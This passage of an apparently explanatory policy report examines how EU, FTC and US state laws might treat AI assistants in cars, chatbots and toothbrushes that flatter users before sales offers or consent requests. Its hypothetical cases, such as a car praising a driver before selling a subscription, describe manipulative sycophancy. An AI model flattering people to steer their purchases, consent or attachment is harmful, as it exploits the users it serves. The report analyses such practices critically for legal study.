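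Article 10 of the new law would largely close the gap for appliances. It forbids any trader, platform or not, to run an online interface in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The Digital Services Act defines an online interface as any software. If courts read the new law the same way, a connected car's assistant would qualify. Courts would also have to decide what "manipulate" means. An obvious compliment before a sales offer is manipulation on some philosophical accounts, but not on those that require the influence to be hidden.

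The proposal also blacklists designs that are always unfair, and the Commission could extend the list. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) mentions free trials that quietly turn into paid subscriptions, which describes Dana's free month well. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for some widespread infringements.

Two other changes matter for flattery. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome a clause under which continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision". Praise that kept Dana talking to her car could then be unfair even if she bought nothing. They also note that vulnerability could result from personal circumstances as well as age or disability. The circumstance must be grave enough to impair someone's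 judgement, so a recent bereavement might count but a tiring day at work probably wouldn't.

Article 12 would ban adverts targeted through profiling that uses sensitive data, including health data. A car that used a watch's sleep record to pick the evening when Dana was most tired might break this rule. The Commission left out a broader ban on personalised adverts that exploit vulnerabilities, although its own impact assessment had favoured one. If the car instead inferred her tiredness from her steering, Article 12 might not protect her.

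### Unfairness, deception and consent in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission can act against dark patterns that are "unfair or deceptive" without needing a law that mentions them. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh.

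If Dana lived in America, her best argument would again be the missing price. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has experience with subscription traps. In 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made cancelling difficult. If the price had been disclosed, the Premium offer would be hard to call unfair, because Dana could avoid the loss by saying no. The FTC's test is otherwise easier to meet than the AI Act's, since the FTC has long held that a small loss to many people can add up to substantial injury. Margaret may be unable to avoid the loss by saying no. A claim that the vitamins help her memory would also be deceptive, whether or not a compliment came first.

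Several state privacy laws also invalidate consent obtained through dark patterns. California defines a dark pattern as an interface with the "substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice", according to a State Assembly bill analysis. Suppose Dana's car says, "You're such a considerate driver! Shall I share your trips with our partners?" If a court found that the praise had this effect, her yes would not count as consent. The carmaker could then be liable for sharing the data, much as GM faced legal action over its handling of Smart Driver's records. However, these laws protect data and would not cancel her Premium subscription. Their consent rules also help only where a company needs consent, and California lets companies use data in many ways until the customer opts out.

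### Laws that mention praise

Washington State has gone further for children. Its legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires companies to take reasonable measures against techniques that draw children into an emotional relationship with a companion chatbot or prolong one. These techniques include "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use". The rule applies if the company knows that a user is under 18 or aims the chatbot at children, so it wouldn't protect Dana or Margaret.

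It might apply to a talking toothbrush, if the toothbrush can hold humanlike conversations and sustain a relationship from one day to the next. Telling a four-year-old "You're the best brusher in the world!" to get them through two minutes of brushing would probably be acceptable, but praise designed to keep the child chatting afterwards probably would not be.

The chatbot laws of Washington, California and Oregon all exempt some smart speakers, but the terms vary (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*). Washington and California exempt a stand-alone voice assistant only if it doesn't sustain a relationship or produce responses likely to stir the user's emotions. A speaker that flatters users effectively could therefore lose its exemption in those states. Oregon exempts stand-alone speakers without that condition. A car's assistant couldn't use the exemption in any of the three states,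 because a car is not a stand-alone speaker.

*S. 9051* (2026), a New York State Senate bill introduced in January, addresses flattery more directly. It would restrict chatbots that "prioritize flattery or sycophancy with the user over the user's safety". It also covers only minors, and would let the state's attorney general seek up to $25,000 per violation. The bill treats a chatbot's use of "I" or "me" for itself as an unsafe feature, so a car that told a 17-year-old "I've found a quicker route" could break that rule even if it didn't flatter them.

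These proposals are part of a wider movement. Twelve states had enacted AI companion chatbot laws by mid-2026, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). In September, the European Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would ban chatbots open to children from simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, doubts that companies can predict when attachment will become dependency. A model's training can also make it agreeable, which the relevant article doesn't expressly address.

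### The dispute over new rules

European consumer groups, including their umbrella organisation BEUC, think existing law is out of date. BEUC's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) puts the financial harm from unfair digital practices at €7.9 billion or more a year. BEUC wants the legal concept of the average consumer to recognise that anyone can be vulnerable online. DSA Observatory (2026) traces the harm to a conflict between what providers want from users and what users want for themselves. On that view, banning specific tricks isn't enough, because companies would still have a reason to invent others. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) argues that the Commission's proposal still leaves too much of the work to users.

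*The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* (Goutbeek, 2025) reports that Apple, Google, TikTok and other technology companies told the Commission that existing law already addresses these harms. They are right about the worst part of Dana's message, since the 2005 directive already covers the missing price. But a new rule would have to cover cases where the carmaker states the price and makes cancelling easy, because the compliment might still sell Premium to people who don't want it for long, and it would probably be lawful under current law in both Europe and America.

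It is unclear whether lawmakers can fill this gap without also banning ordinary politeness. Reason Foundation's testimony on Washington's bill, *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), objected that "excessive praise" was undefined. The American think tank expects courts to argue about tone, context and intent, and cautious companies to remove harmless friendliness. It prefers rules that anyone can test, such as requiring chatbots to disclose that they aren't human.

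Washington's wording partly meets this objection because it covers only praise designed to create attachment or prolong use, which an ordinary "well done" is not. The word "excessive" remains a problem, since even the teachers and researchers in Vennemeyer and colleagues' study often disagreed about what counts as excessive. A narrower rule, adapted from Nepal and colleagues' advice to designers, could forbid a device from praising a user and making a paid offer in the same turn. Anyone with a recording could check compliance, and ordinary courtesy would still be allowed. Companies could evade the rule by having the device praise the user a minute earlier, so it would also need a minimum time between the praise and the offer.

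### What a complainant would have to prove

The exact burden depends on the law, but a case about flattery would usually need evidence on these points:

| Point to prove | Useful evidence | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| The device praises regardless of merit, or mainly before offers | Logs of performance, praise and offers | Mostly the company |
| The praise changes decisions | Trials of the same offer with and without praise | The company |
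| The company wanted or knew of this effect | Sales targets, internal research, customer complaints | The company |
| Somebody lost out | Bills, attempts to cancel, medical records | The complainant |

The law doesn't always require intent, but the AI Act's "purposefully" and Washington's "designed to" make it worth proving. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), by three former officials of American consumer agencies, lists questions that would help prove it. They cover whether a company has compared flattering and unflattering versions of a model to see which sold more paid accounts, and whether executives' pay depends on user growth or daily messages. A carmaker that had tested forty compliments and kept the one that led to the most sales would find it hard to call the wording an accident.

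Even with a perfect trial, Dana might not win her own case. In the invented trial, 80 drivers accepted the offer after a compliment, but about 50 of them would have accepted anyway. The chance that the compliment caused any one acceptance is 30 in 80, or 37.5%. If Dana sued to get her money back and had to show that the compliment more likely than not made her buy, these figures alone would count against her. A regulator could use the same trial to show that the compliment changed decisions across the group. Under the 2005 directive, a court would still have to judge whether the average consumer was likely to be swayed, because that test isn't statistical.

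To sue in Washington, families must also show injury to their business or property. The state treats a breach of its chatbot law as a breach of its Consumer Protection Act, which sets that requirement for private claims. Parents who paid for a cartoon voice after a toothbrush flattered their child could cite the payment as injury. If the only harm was that the child became too attached to the toothbrush, they would probably have to leave the case to the attorney general.

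Under New York's bill, if someone harmed themselves after a chatbot encouraged it, the court would presume the chatbot had contributed unless the company proved otherwise. A similar presumption for purchases would require the carmaker, which can run the experiment, to show that its compliment made no difference.
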